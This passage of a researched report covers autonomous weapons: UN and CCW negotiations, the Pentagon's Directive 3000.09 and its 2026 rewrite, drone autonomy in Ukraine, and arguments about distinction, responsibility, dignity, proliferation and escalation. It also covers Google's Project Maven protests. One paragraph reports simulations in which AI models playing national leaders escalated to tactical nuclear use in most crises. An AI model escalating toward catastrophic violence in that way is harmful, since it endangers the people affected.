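| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |

The 2023 resolution asked Secretary-General António Guterres to collect governments' views. The 2024 resolution arranged two days of consultations in New York, open to countries outside the CCW. Russia voted against all three resolutions. The United States voted for the first and against the third. The Assembly had not moved much closer to a treaty between those votes, but the United States had elected a new president.

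None of these resolutions is binding, but the Assembly can start treaty negotiations if enough members want them. It did so for nuclear weapons, and in 2017 a large majority of governments adopted a treaty prohibiting them. No country that has nuclear weapons has joined. The landmine treaty, which governments negotiated outside the CCW after its members had agreed on weak rules, is a more encouraging example. The United States largely followed it for years, although it never joined. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have to choose between strong rules without the main producers and weak rules that include them.

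Guterres had asked for a binding treaty by 2026. Before the CCW's conference that November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that this effort failed. On 21 November the conference agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without saying whether it would be binding. According to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), most governments came to the conference favouring a binding agreement, while the United States and Russia were reluctant.

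Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it might fall short. The campaign called it a "watered-down mandate". Both descriptions are fair. Drafting a text requires the experts to settle on definitions, which they had avoided for 12 years. But in 2028 they will again need consensus, including from the countries that objected to a binding treaty.

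### The Pentagon's own rule

On 21 November 2012, two days after Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, one of the first national policies on autonomy in weapons. It requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it sets up an approval process for weapons that choose their own targets. It does not ban these weapons or require a human to approve every shot, though people often describe it in those ways.

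The 2023 revision of the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires two rounds of approval for the weapons it covers. The Pentagon's heads of policy and research and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development begins. The heads of policy and acquisition and the Vice Chairman must approve it again before any unit receives it. If engineers substantially change its algorithms or intended targets, the process starts over.

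Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only what an operator has selected, are exempt from this review. So are autonomous weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship against incoming missiles, provided that an operator supervises them and they do not target people. The 2023 version also exempted weapons that defend unmanned vehicles. The directive does not apply to cyber weapons or mines.

The directive requires all weapons within its scope to pass realistic tests, including against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Ornstein, Smith and Suchman had raised the difficulty of such testing in relation to Strategic Computing. The directive requires "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work, but does not specify how much is sufficient or how many tests would provide it.

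In 2019 a spokesperson told the trade publication Breaking Defense that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review", the directive's special review. Either nobody had proposed a weapon that needed it, or officials had granted waivers, which the directive allows when the military need is urgent. A legislative provision listed in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, would require the Pentagon to report each waiver to Congress within 30 days and explain it. Program managers may also have chosen exempt designs to avoid the trouble of a review, in which case the directive would have restrained them even though no weapon was rejected.

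### Did the critics shape the directive?

*Losing Humanity* and the campaign came too late to have caused the 2012 directive, which officials had been drafting for many months. Sharkey's warnings are a more plausible influence, since he had been making them for five years and had spoken to military audiences. But in 2006, a year before Sharkey's article appeared, the Army was already paying Arkin to study how a robot might obey the laws of war.

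The people responsible for the directive gave other reasons. Scharre led the group that drafted it, and in his book *Army of None* (2018) he describes officers and engineers who did not know what the Pentagon would allow them to build. He also examines accidents from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft and killed three airmen. The directive's stated purpose was to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", the Pentagon's term for mistaken attacks. Ashton Carter, the physicist who had assessed the missile shield for Congress in 1984, signed it as Deputy Secretary of Defense. In a 2022 essay in *Daedalus*, he explained his concern by imagining a press conference after a strike had killed innocent people, where he could not have told reporters that the machine did it.

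Carter's reason resembles one of the campaign's arguments, that somebody must be held responsible for a killing. He may not have taken it from the campaigners, since an official who might face that press conference could think of it on his own.

The 2023 revision is a better test, because by then the campaign had been working for ten years. Pentagon directives come up for renewal after a decade, and FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* quotes Michael Horowitz, the official in charge, confirming that discussions were under way. In the official announcement, carried in ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), the Pentagon attributed the changes to new technology, a reorganised department and a different security environment, and said that the core "remains unchanged". The revision added the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI and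 made the procedure clearer. One commentator told Breaking Defense that this clarity was meant to give project managers "a green light", which no campaigner had asked for, by showing them exactly what they had to do.

The Pentagon probably influenced the campaign's diplomacy more than the campaign influenced it. Heyns's 2013 report defined the weapons in almost the same words as the Pentagon's directive. American diplomats then cited the directive in Geneva as proof that a responsible country could regulate itself. When campaigners proposed "meaningful human control" as the standard for a treaty, the Americans insisted on "appropriate levels of human judgment", which permits very little human judgment if officials consider that appropriate.

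The diplomatic pressure may still have had an indirect effect. In February 2023 the United States published a voluntary declaration on responsible military use of AI, which more than 50 governments later endorsed. The declaration gave American officials something to offer instead of a treaty, and they would have had less need for it without the talks in Geneva.

### Autonomy in Ukraine

While the diplomats argued about definitions, the war in Ukraine gave armies a practical reason to want autonomy. Both sides jam the radio links that pilots use to fly small attack drones, and a drone that loses its link in the last few hundred metres usually misses. Manufacturers therefore added cameras and software that keep the drone on course after the pilot has marked a target. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025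 that such software raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent.

A person still chooses the target in these attacks, so under the Pentagon's definition the drones are semi-autonomous and need no senior review. But in 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its drones had found and attacked targets without an operator, on a small scale. Activists quoted by ABC News in November 2026 said such attacks had occurred in a few places around the world but were not yet widespread. Making a semi-autonomous drone autonomous may take only a software update, and an outsider examining the wreckage could not easily tell which kind it was.

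CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the usual definition of an autonomous weapon now misses the most important part, the software. Software increasingly combines sensor data, selects targets and recommends when to strike them, and an ordinary weapon then carries out the attack. CSIS would treat that software as a weapon system in its own right. If regulators agreed, they would have to examine much that neither the directive nor the CCW was designed for.

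### A new directive and a new command

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also tells the national security agencies to speed up their use of AI by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", although it asks for reliable and controllable systems. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes officials hurrying to meet the deadline.

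The lawmaker was Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, who wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order. He warned that hastily tested weapons might kill American troops or civilians in allied countries, and that an ally might then close its bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy that understood this could try to cause such an accident. Gallego made these feasibility arguments in terms of American military power, and did not say that machines should never choose targets.

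In 2026 the Pentagon told the news site NOTUS that under its directive on autonomous weapons "a human operator has always been in the loop". The 2023 text contains no such requirement, and much of it describes how to get approval for weapons that select and attack targets without an operator.

Congress may make the rule harder to change. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee put the human-judgment requirement and the review process into its draft of the annual defence bill. The draft would require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, that the weapon keep records of how it selected targets, and that the Pentagon collect reports of failures and near misses. It would also forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. But it also urges the Pentagon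 to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI, and the office that would check the testing faces a proposed two-thirds budget cut.

The committee also recommended a separate command for robotic and autonomous systems, and Hegseth announced one on 30 September. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the plan to bring the armed forces' scattered drone programs together under a four-star officer. Creating such a command takes an act of Congress, but the memo, dated nine days after the Geneva decision, says the secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't pass one. The memo's target for having the command operating is 1 October 2027, before the CCW's text is due.

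## Which arguments against autonomous weapons survive better technology?

Pentagon officials and the diplomats in Geneva both want autonomous weapons to be reliable. If engineers achieve that, some objections to these weapons will become weaker. Others don't depend on reliability, and two become more serious as the weapons improve, because reliable weapons are more useful to armies and terrorists.

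### Telling combatants from civilians

Sharkey (2012) argued in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* that robots could not be relied on to follow two rules in the laws of war. The rule of distinction requires soldiers to attack only combatants and military objects, and the rule of proportionality forbids attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians compared with the military advantage.

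He thought robots lacked three things they would need to distinguish civilians from combatants. Their sensors could show that something was a human being but not much more. Programmers could not give them a usable definition of a civilian, because the law defines one only as a person who is not a combatant. They also lacked the common sense to interpret an unclear scene. Israel's Harpy, a drone that dives onto radar transmitters, can check whether a signal is friendly but not whether the radar belongs to an anti-aircraft battery or sits on the roof of a school. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) adds that a soldier can tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter only by understanding what each intends.

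Sharkey expected only limited visual discrimination, in narrow circumstances, within 50 years, but progress has been much faster. Neural networks learn from labelled examples, so nobody has to write down the definition he said was missing. Current AI models can also describe what the people in a photograph are doing and suggest why.

But someone still has to label the examples used to train and test the software. Labelling tanks is easy, but labelling people is hard because a civilian loses legal protection only while taking a direct part in the fighting. A farmer is a lawful target while laying a mine, but generally not while ploughing his field the next morning. After an attack, the attackers often cannot find out what the dead person was doing, so engineers lack trustworthy examples for both training and testing.

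Proportionality is harder still. Sharkey distinguished the easy problem of choosing the weapon that does the least damage around a target from the hard problem of deciding whether to attack at all. American forces already had software they called "bugsplat" for the easy problem. In his example, the software might reduce the deaths at a nearby school from 200 children to 50, but it could not determine whether the target justified killing 50 children. Commanders disagree about such cases, and the only legal standard is what a reasonable commander would do. Engineers could train a program to predict what experienced officers would decide and measure how often it agreed with them, but high agreement would not show that its decisions were good.

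### Arkin's law-abiding robots

Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology replied that autonomous weapons should be compared with real soldiers, who commit war crimes. He wrote in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* that "simply being human is the weakest point in the kill chain". Soldiers take revenge for dead friends, panic, and shoot first to protect themselves. A robot can wait until someone fires at it, because losing it costs only money. Fear also doesn't make it ignore evidence. Arkin's example was the American cruiser Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after interpreting what they saw as the attack they expected.

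Arkin designed an "ethical governor" that checks each attack proposed by the robot's ordinary software against a list of prohibitions taken from the laws of war and the rules for that mission. The attack can proceed only if no prohibition applies and the robot's orders require it to fire. The governor then searches for a weapon and a firing position that keep the expected harm to civilians within a set limit, and blocks the attack if it finds none. Arkin also included a variable called "guilt", which rises when the robot does more damage than predicted and eventually switches off its weapons.

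Sharkey pointed out that the governor can apply a rule against shooting civilians only if another part of the robot has already recognised a civilian, and Arkin left that part for others to invent. Sharkey also objected to describing such machines in moral terms. If a court makes the owner of a care home install a thermostat so that the residents do not freeze, nobody calls the thermostat ethical. He feared that words such as "humane" would lead officers to trust robots with decisions the robots could not make.

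Arkin claimed less than his critics sometimes suggest. He tested his prototype only in simulation, supported a moratorium on deploying such weapons, and thought robots would outperform soldiers but "not soon and not easily". In a later article, he proposed limiting such weapons to high-intensity wars between states and to specialised missions such as clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding the border between the two Koreas.

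A more serious problem for Arkin is that armies can use remotely operated robots instead of frightened soldiers or autonomous robots. A remote operator is also safe and can also wait. The philosopher Peter Asaro has argued that if software becomes better than people at recognising civilians, an army can use it to warn the operator. Arkin's case is therefore strongest where an enemy jams the radio link or the fighting is too fast for an operator.

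### A classifier that is 99 percent accurate

In a hypothetical town of 100,000 people, 100 are combatants. A swarm of drones examines everyone, using software that flags 99 of every 100 combatants and wrongly flags 1 of every 100 civilians.

The software flags 99 of the 100 combatants. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 civilians, or 1 percent. Only 99 of the 1,098 people flagged, or 9 percent, are combatants. If the drones attacked everyone flagged, they would hit about ten civilians for each combatant.

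In general, let *p* be the share of combatants in the population, *s* the share of combatants that the software flags, and *f* the share of civilians it wrongly flags. The share of flagged people who really are combatants is then

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged | Share who are combatants |
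|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| Software finds every combatant | 100 | 999 | 9% |
| Software wrongly flags 1 civilian in 1,000 | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| Software wrongly flags 1 civilian in 10,000 | 99 | 10 | 91% |
| Drones search an area with 100 combatants and 900 civilians | 99 | 9 | 92% |
| An equally accurate second sensor must agree, and its errors are independent | 98 | 10 | 91% |
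| The second sensor repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 98 | 504 | 16% |

Getting better at finding combatants barely changes the result, because the main problem is mistaking civilians for combatants, and civilians outnumber combatants 999 to 1. Making a hundred times fewer of those mistakes helps enormously. A commander can also greatly improve the result by using the same imperfect software where most of the civilians have left.

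A second sensor helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. A man carrying a long pipe may look like he is carrying a rifle on both an ordinary camera and a heat-sensing one. The Eastport group's plan for independent battle groups had the same weakness, because the groups could all make the same mistake.

The example also leaves out the enemy's reaction. Combatants who learn what the software looks for will try to look like civilians, and if engineers then loosen its criteria, it will flag more real civilians. Parnas had made a similar point about software that depends on assumptions about the enemy. A human observer with the same error rates would do no better in this town, but no army would ask soldiers to judge 100,000 strangers one by one. Automation makes a search on that scale practical, and so leads to mistakes that would not otherwise have been made.

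### How reliable are current systems?

Some recognition software now does far better than 99 percent. London's Metropolitan Police reported that in the year to September 2025 its live face-recognition cameras scanned more than three million faces and produced about 2,000 alerts, 10 of them false. At that rate the software would wrongly flag fewer than one of the town's 99,900 civilians. But the police were looking for particular people whose photographs they had, in places they had chosen, and an officer could question a person before doing anything else. An army rarely has photographs of all the enemy's soldiers, and it cannot tell from a face whether someone is fighting.

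False-match rates also vary between systems and between groups of people. In December 2025 Britain's National Physical Laboratory published a test of another face-recognition program the police used. At one setting, the program produced false matches for 5.5 percent of Black subjects and 0.04 percent of white subjects. In the imaginary town, it would wrongly flag about 5,500 civilians at the first rate and about 40 at the second.

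The closest wartime case to the example comes from Gaza. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in 2024 that a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that the army had approved the program after a sample check found it right about 90 percent of the time. That figure corresponds to the last column of the table, so it already accounts for the number of civilians, but it would still mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists and said it had only a database for cross-checking intelligence.

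Software may already plan attacks better than people do. The US Air Force reported that in DASH-3, a 2025 experiment, the best software produced tactically sound battle plans 97 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for human teams, who also took far longer. The planners did not have to decide who was a civilian. Simpler tasks can still go wrong. Reuters described a US Navy test off California the same year in which one drone boat stalled and another ran into it and vaulted over its deck.

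Armies do not publish error rates for weapons that choose human targets in combat, so outsiders cannot tell how close these weapons are to a soldier's standard. Sharkey's argument is clearly weaker than it was in 2012. It is weakest when the targets are warships and tanks, and strongest where fighters without uniforms live among civilians.

### Who answers for a robot's crime?

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, set aside the question of accuracy. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. It has not malfunctioned or mistaken them for anyone else, but may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asked who should face trial for the machine's decision.

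He did not think the programmers could be held responsible. They may have warned the army of the risk, and a machine that learns from experience will do things they could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. Commanding officers already answer for artillery shells that land in the wrong place, but a shell does not select a target. The more the machine really chooses for itself, the less fair it is to punish the officer for its choice. Nobody can punish the machine either, because punishment requires something that can suffer.

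Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child with a rifle makes decisions his commander does not control, but is too young to bear full responsibility for them. Sparrow argued that a just war requires someone who can be held responsible for each killing, and concluded that armies should not use weapons that leave nobody responsible.

Arkin replied that a robot has no moral agency, so it is a weapon like any other and a human is always responsible for using it. Sparrow had accepted this for the weapons of 2007. His argument applies only to a machine so independent that its commander is not responsible for what it does, but not independent enough to be blamed itself. It is not obvious that any machine fits this description. An officer who releases a weapon without knowing what it will attack has still made a choice, and it seems fair to hold him responsible for it.

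Reliability complicates this answer because it makes the cases Sparrow described less common but makes it harder to blame anyone for them. An officer who releases a weapon that attacks the wrong people one time in ten is reckless and deserves the blame. If the weapon does so one time in a million, he has behaved reasonably, and it is hard to blame anyone for the rare disaster. Sparrow allowed that accidents happen in any war, and objected only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. A very reliable weapon might escape his objection if its rare failures count as accidents.

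Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) examines the problem under criminal and civil law. Commanders are normally liable for subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. That rule assumes the subordinate committed a crime, but a machine cannot form criminal intent. In his 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns listed some remedies. Governments could name the responsible person before each mission, divide responsibility among several people, or require weapons to record what they do. A legislature could also simply make the officer liable. This would close the legal gap, but Sparrow would call it unfair to the officer.

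### Dignity and due process

Heyns also asked whether autonomous killing would be wrong even if robots obeyed the laws of war and saved lives on average. He called this "an overriding consideration", because if the answer is yes, no level of performance can justify the weapons. In his view, a human being should deliberate before taking any life, an enemy soldier's as well as a civilian's, and accept the moral burden of taking it. He compared autonomous weapons to a "mechanized pesticide", because leaving the decision to a machine would treat people like pests. He added that soldiers sometimes show more mercy than the law requires, whereas engineers would design a robot to meet the legal minimum.

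Asaro made the argument in legal terms. Human rights law forbids arbitrary killing, and he argued that any killing is arbitrary unless a person has considered whether it is justified. He compared this to a defendant's right to have human beings hear the case. Even a computer that matched the verdicts of the best judges would not satisfy that right, because the right concerns how a verdict is reached.

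But it is hard to see why being killed by a robot is less dignified than being killed by a mortar shell fired by someone who never saw the victim. Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that somebody decided to fire the shell. But somebody also decides to release an autonomous weapon, so the disagreement is about how specific the human decision has to be. The comparison with a trial is also limited, because soldiers may lawfully shoot enemy combatants on sight, without a hearing. Asaro's argument fits police work better, because the police may use lethal force only as a last resort.

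Rejecting autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity also means accepting more avoidable deaths as the machines improve. Suppose a campaign would kill 1,000 civilians if soldiers fought it and 800 if robots did. Anyone who still rejects the robots has to explain why the process matters more than 200 lives. Heyns's wording suggests that he would accept the extra deaths, but many people would not, particularly if they lived where the campaign was fought.

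Some supporters of the principle do not claim to have proved it. ICRAC had declared that a human being must be personally responsible for any decision to use violent force. ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* explains that nobody claimed to derive this from law, philosophy or science, and adds, "We declared a new principle." Sparrow moved towards a similar position in *Robots and respect* (2016). He granted that the case for autonomous targeting in some restricted settings was stronger than critics had admitted, but argued against the practice on the grounds that even enemies are owed respect.

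### Mass killing by a few people

Stuart Russell worried more about autonomous weapons spreading than about them making mistakes. The 2015 open letter he helped to organise warned that they could become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". It argued that, unlike nuclear weapons, they need no rare materials, so they would reach black markets, dictators and terrorists once large armies started mass-producing them. The letter said they would be ideal for assassinations and for "selectively killing a particular ethnic group".

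Autonomy matters to this argument because it reduces the number of people an attacker needs. If every drone needs a pilot, attacking with 10,000 drones at once takes 10,000 trained pilots who are willing to commit murder. If the drones find their own victims, one person can launch them all. At $500 each, roughly the price of a small attack drone in Ukraine, they would cost $5 million. Heyns quoted the remark that robots do not stage coups, and a dictator who had them would also no longer depend on soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

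A killer who does not care about hitting civilians can use the 99 percent classifier from the recognition example without improving it, and someone who wants to kill every man of fighting age could use a less capable one.

One objection is that thousands of drones are hard to transport and launch, and that cities would defend themselves. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service smuggled 117 drones into Russia on lorries and used them to attack bombers at several air bases. The attack shows that hidden launches are possible, but it took a state agency about 18 months to prepare, and each drone had its own pilot. Defences will also improve, but radio jamming, one of the cheapest, does little against a drone that does not need a radio link.

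Another objection is that terrorists would ignore a ban. Supporters of a ban reply that few terrorists could build such weapons in quantity, and that a ban would keep arms factories from producing millions for them to steal or buy. This reply is plausible for specialised weapons, but less so for software that turns an ordinary drone into a weapon, since anyone can copy software.

### Escalation at machine speed

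Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the Pentagon's directive, has warned of a "flash war", a phrase he took from the flash crash of 6 May 2010. Automated trading helped to push the Dow Jones share index down by about 9 percent that day before it recovered most of the loss within minutes. Exchanges responded by strengthening automatic pauses in trading, but no equivalent authority could impose a pause on two hostile armies.

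Programs can interact badly even when each works as intended. In 2011, two Amazon booksellers used software to price the same textbook about flies. One program set its price at 0.998 times the other's, and the other set its price at 1.27 times the first's. Each round raised the prices by about 27 percent, until one copy cost more than $23 million. A price starting at $100 would take about 52 rounds to get that high. The programs changed their prices about once a day, so people had weeks to notice, whereas weapons could react to each other that many times in seconds.

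Jürgen Altmann and the German political scientist Frank Sauer applied this reasoning to a military crisis in the journal Survival in 2017. They imagined two countries whose swarms of armed drones patrol close to each other. Each swarm risks destruction if it fires second, so its programmers make it react at once. A glint of sunlight mistaken for a rocket's flame might start a battle. Neither country can test its software against the other's, because both keep their programs secret.

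In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve more than a handful of missiles. He had minutes to think, which is longer than anyone would have with a swarm.

Better sensors would remove some false alarms, but faster weapons would leave less time to correct the rest. Sparrow noted in 2007 that weapons that wait for human approval would lose to weapons that fire without it, so each country has a reason to remove the human if it expects its rival to do the same. Governments could program their weapons to hold fire until attacked, since robots, as Arkin pointed out, can risk being hit first. But governments will be reluctant to do this if they might lose a fleet in the first exchange.

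No flash war has happened, so the evidence comes from markets, near misses and simulations. In February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London reported on 21 simulated nuclear crises in which three leading AI models played national leaders. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of them. Nothing real was at stake, and because the models acted as leaders rather than controlling drones, the result is more relevant to AI advisers than to autonomous weapons.

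### Sorting the arguments

| Argument | Effect of better performance |
|---|---|
| Machines cannot distinguish combatants from civilians | Weakens it, most for military equipment and least for fighters without uniforms |
| Machines cannot judge proportionality | Weakens it a little, since nobody has agreed answers to test against |
| Nobody is responsible | Leaves it largely untouched: fewer cases, but harder ones |
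| Machine killing violates dignity or due process | Leaves it untouched but raises the cost of acting on it |
| A few people could kill many | Strengthens it |
| Opposing systems could escalate too fast | Mostly strengthens it, though better sensors cause fewer false alarms |

The last two arguments are hard to classify as objections about either feasibility or principle. They predict harm from weapons that work, so engineers cannot answer them by fixing faults, but evidence about defences or safeguards could still weaken them.

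### What "meaningful human control" leaves undefined

Negotiators adopted the arguments about errors and responsibility most readily. The main document in Geneva, the *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), is a draft by the CCW's expert group. It would forbid using a weapon if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires, and it calls for realistic testing. It also keeps the 2019 principle on human responsibility. The dignity argument appears only as a call for "due regard for ethical considerations". The draft has no rule on cheap mass production or on interactions between rival systems, although its limits on where, how long and how often a weapon may attack would make runaway escalation less likely.

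Armed forces have been more selective about which arguments they address. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons covers errors but not whether a machine should ever take a life. Reuters reported in March 2026 (via ThePrint) that Russia and the United States thought existing law was enough, while other governments wanted new rules to close gaps in accountability.

The idea of human control drew the most support. The British organisation Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. People who worry about errors, responsibility or dignity can all support it without agreeing on a reason. The draft in Geneva uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the campaigners' preferred term, "control", with the Americans', "judgement". In a 2025 CCW working paper, a group of governments welcomed "growing convergence" around this wording. But according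 to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025), delegates were still debating what it meant that September.

For example, one officer in the imaginary town confines a drone to a single street for an hour and allows it ten attacks. This officer has real control over the weapon's effects, but never sees the people it will kill and has no control over individual killings. Another officer approves every target, but has 20 seconds for each and always agrees, which is roughly how +972's sources described their work with Lavender. That officer has formal control over each killing but may have no real influence on any of them.

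An earlier draft would have dealt with the second officer by treating a weapon as autonomous if it needed "only nominal human input" after activation. Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) supported this clause as a way to close a loophole, but the December 2025 draft omits it. In 2015, Scharre and Michael Horowitz, who later oversaw the directive at the Pentagon, proposed that control is meaningful if operators make informed decisions, know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, and use a tested weapon they have been trained on. This definition is more precise, but someone still has to decide how much information and testing is enough.

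Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) calls for a ban on weapons that inherently lack human control, whatever term the treaty uses for it. It also objects that the drafters dropped a requirement for weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The July 2026 draft restored that requirement, a change that ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomes.

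The Red Cross was less happy that the new draft had no ban on weapons that target people and had dropped a rule limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It gave the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a day. The bus is a lawful target while the troops are aboard, but a weapon that finds it later may kill ordinary passengers. Both rules would keep autonomous weapons away from the cases where recognition is hardest, and a ban on targeting people would also answer much of Heyns's objection.

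Other governments wanted the wording to require less. In a session the UN transcribed, Turkey said that the references to control and judgement created no new legal standards and did not require "constant direct human control" over a weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross returned to the phrase "meaningful human control" when it addressed governments again that November, in *Autonomous weapons* (2026).

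## Did protest and refusal at technology companies change military contracts?

In the spring of 2018, after governments had spent four years in Geneva discussing human control over weapons, some Google employees appealed directly to their own company. They asked it to give up a Pentagon contract, and by June it had agreed.

### Google and the drone video

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were filming far more than its analysts could watch. Some drones recorded around the clock and nobody ever looked at the footage, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. To train Maven's neural networks, people marked vehicles, buildings and other objects in many images. The software then drew boxes around similar objects in new video, and an analyst decided what they meant. Global News quoted the Defense Department as wanting "actionable intelligence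 and insights". Maven did not attack anything by itself, so it was not an autonomous weapon, but The New York Times pointed out that it could improve the targeting of drone strikes.

Google joined in September 2017 as a subcontractor, supplying image-recognition tools and engineers. Most of its employees learned of this in March 2018 from the technology news site Gizmodo. Managers had foreseen that the work could be controversial. Fei-Fei Li, the chief AI scientist of Google's cloud business, had advised colleagues in an email to avoid "at ALL COSTS" any mention of AI when they announced the contract. Diane Greene, who ran the cloud business, told staff the contract was worth $9 million, but leaked emails later showed that managers expected at least $15 million, and perhaps $250 million a year if the project grew.

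The employees wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war". In the text IT-Online (2018) published, they asked him to cancel Maven and to promise that neither Google nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". They expected the software to work and objected on principle to what it would be used for. The letter had more than 3,100 signatures when The New York Times reported on it in early April, and the Software Ethics Casebook, a teaching resource, puts the later total at nearly 4,000. Pulse Nigeria's *Thousands of Google employees asked CEO Sundar Pichai to stop providing AI* counted 70,000 people working for Google's parent company, so under 6 percent of them signed. In May, *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018) cited Gizmodo's report that about a dozen employees had resigned.

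Academics joined in that month with a letter of support from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, the scientists' group that had helped to start the campaign against killer robots. Lucy Suchman wrote it with Peter Asaro and Lilly Irani, a former Google employee who taught at the University of California, San Diego. More than 1,000 scholars eventually signed. They argued that once officers trusted software to recognise targets, letting it attack those targets would be a short step. They also feared that Google might combine its records of people's private lives with military surveillance. In the 1980s, Suchman had helped CPSR make a similar prediction, that a reconnaissance vehicle would turn into a robot tank.

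On 1 June Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019. According to Gizmodo, she said the backlash had been terrible for the company. This is unusually good evidence that protest caused a decision, because the executive responsible gave the backlash as her reason at the time. It does not show how much of the backlash came from employees and how much from the press.

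### A promise with room in it

Pichai published Google's AI Principles six days later. They listed four kinds of application that Google would not pursue:

- technology likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, or other technology whose "principal purpose" was to injure people or directly help to do so
- surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms
- technology whose purpose contravened international law and human rights

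Pichai added that Google would keep working with the armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment and other matters.

This promise was narrower than the ban on all warfare technology that employees had asked for. It did not even clearly exclude Maven, since Google could have argued that the principal purpose of software that labels video is to analyse video. But it had some effect. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. It also said it lacked some of the security certifications the contract required, so the principles may not have been the deciding reason.

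Google soon sought military business again. In December 2022 it won a share of another Pentagon cloud contract, worth up to $9 billion, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. When it revised its AI principles in February 2025, it removed the whole list of excluded applications. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, who announced the change, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. The new principles promised human oversight and respect for international law but did not rule out weapons. The earlier commitment had lasted less than seven years, and no one outside Google could enforce it or stop the company from deleting it.

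### Maven without Google

Palantir, a data-analysis company that had long worked for the armed forces and intelligence agencies, joined Maven shortly after Google left and became its main industrial partner. *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract* (2026) lists a five-year Army contract for $480 million in 2024 and an expansion of about $100 million later that year. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling by another $795 million because it expected many more military users, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract* (2025).

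Maven also gained new functions. Its main product, the Maven Smart System, now combines drone video with radar, satellite images, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. An officer can select an object the software has detected, compare the aircraft or missiles that could reach it, order the strike and watch the result without leaving the program. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps using the system with a cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS reports that American forces used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran.

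On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a "program of record", which gives it a regular place in the defence budget. The military was already using it in every regional command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related network for fiscal 2027. CSIS estimates that Maven has about 80,000 users, but it calculated this by applying Palantir's claim about growth to an older figure of 20,000.

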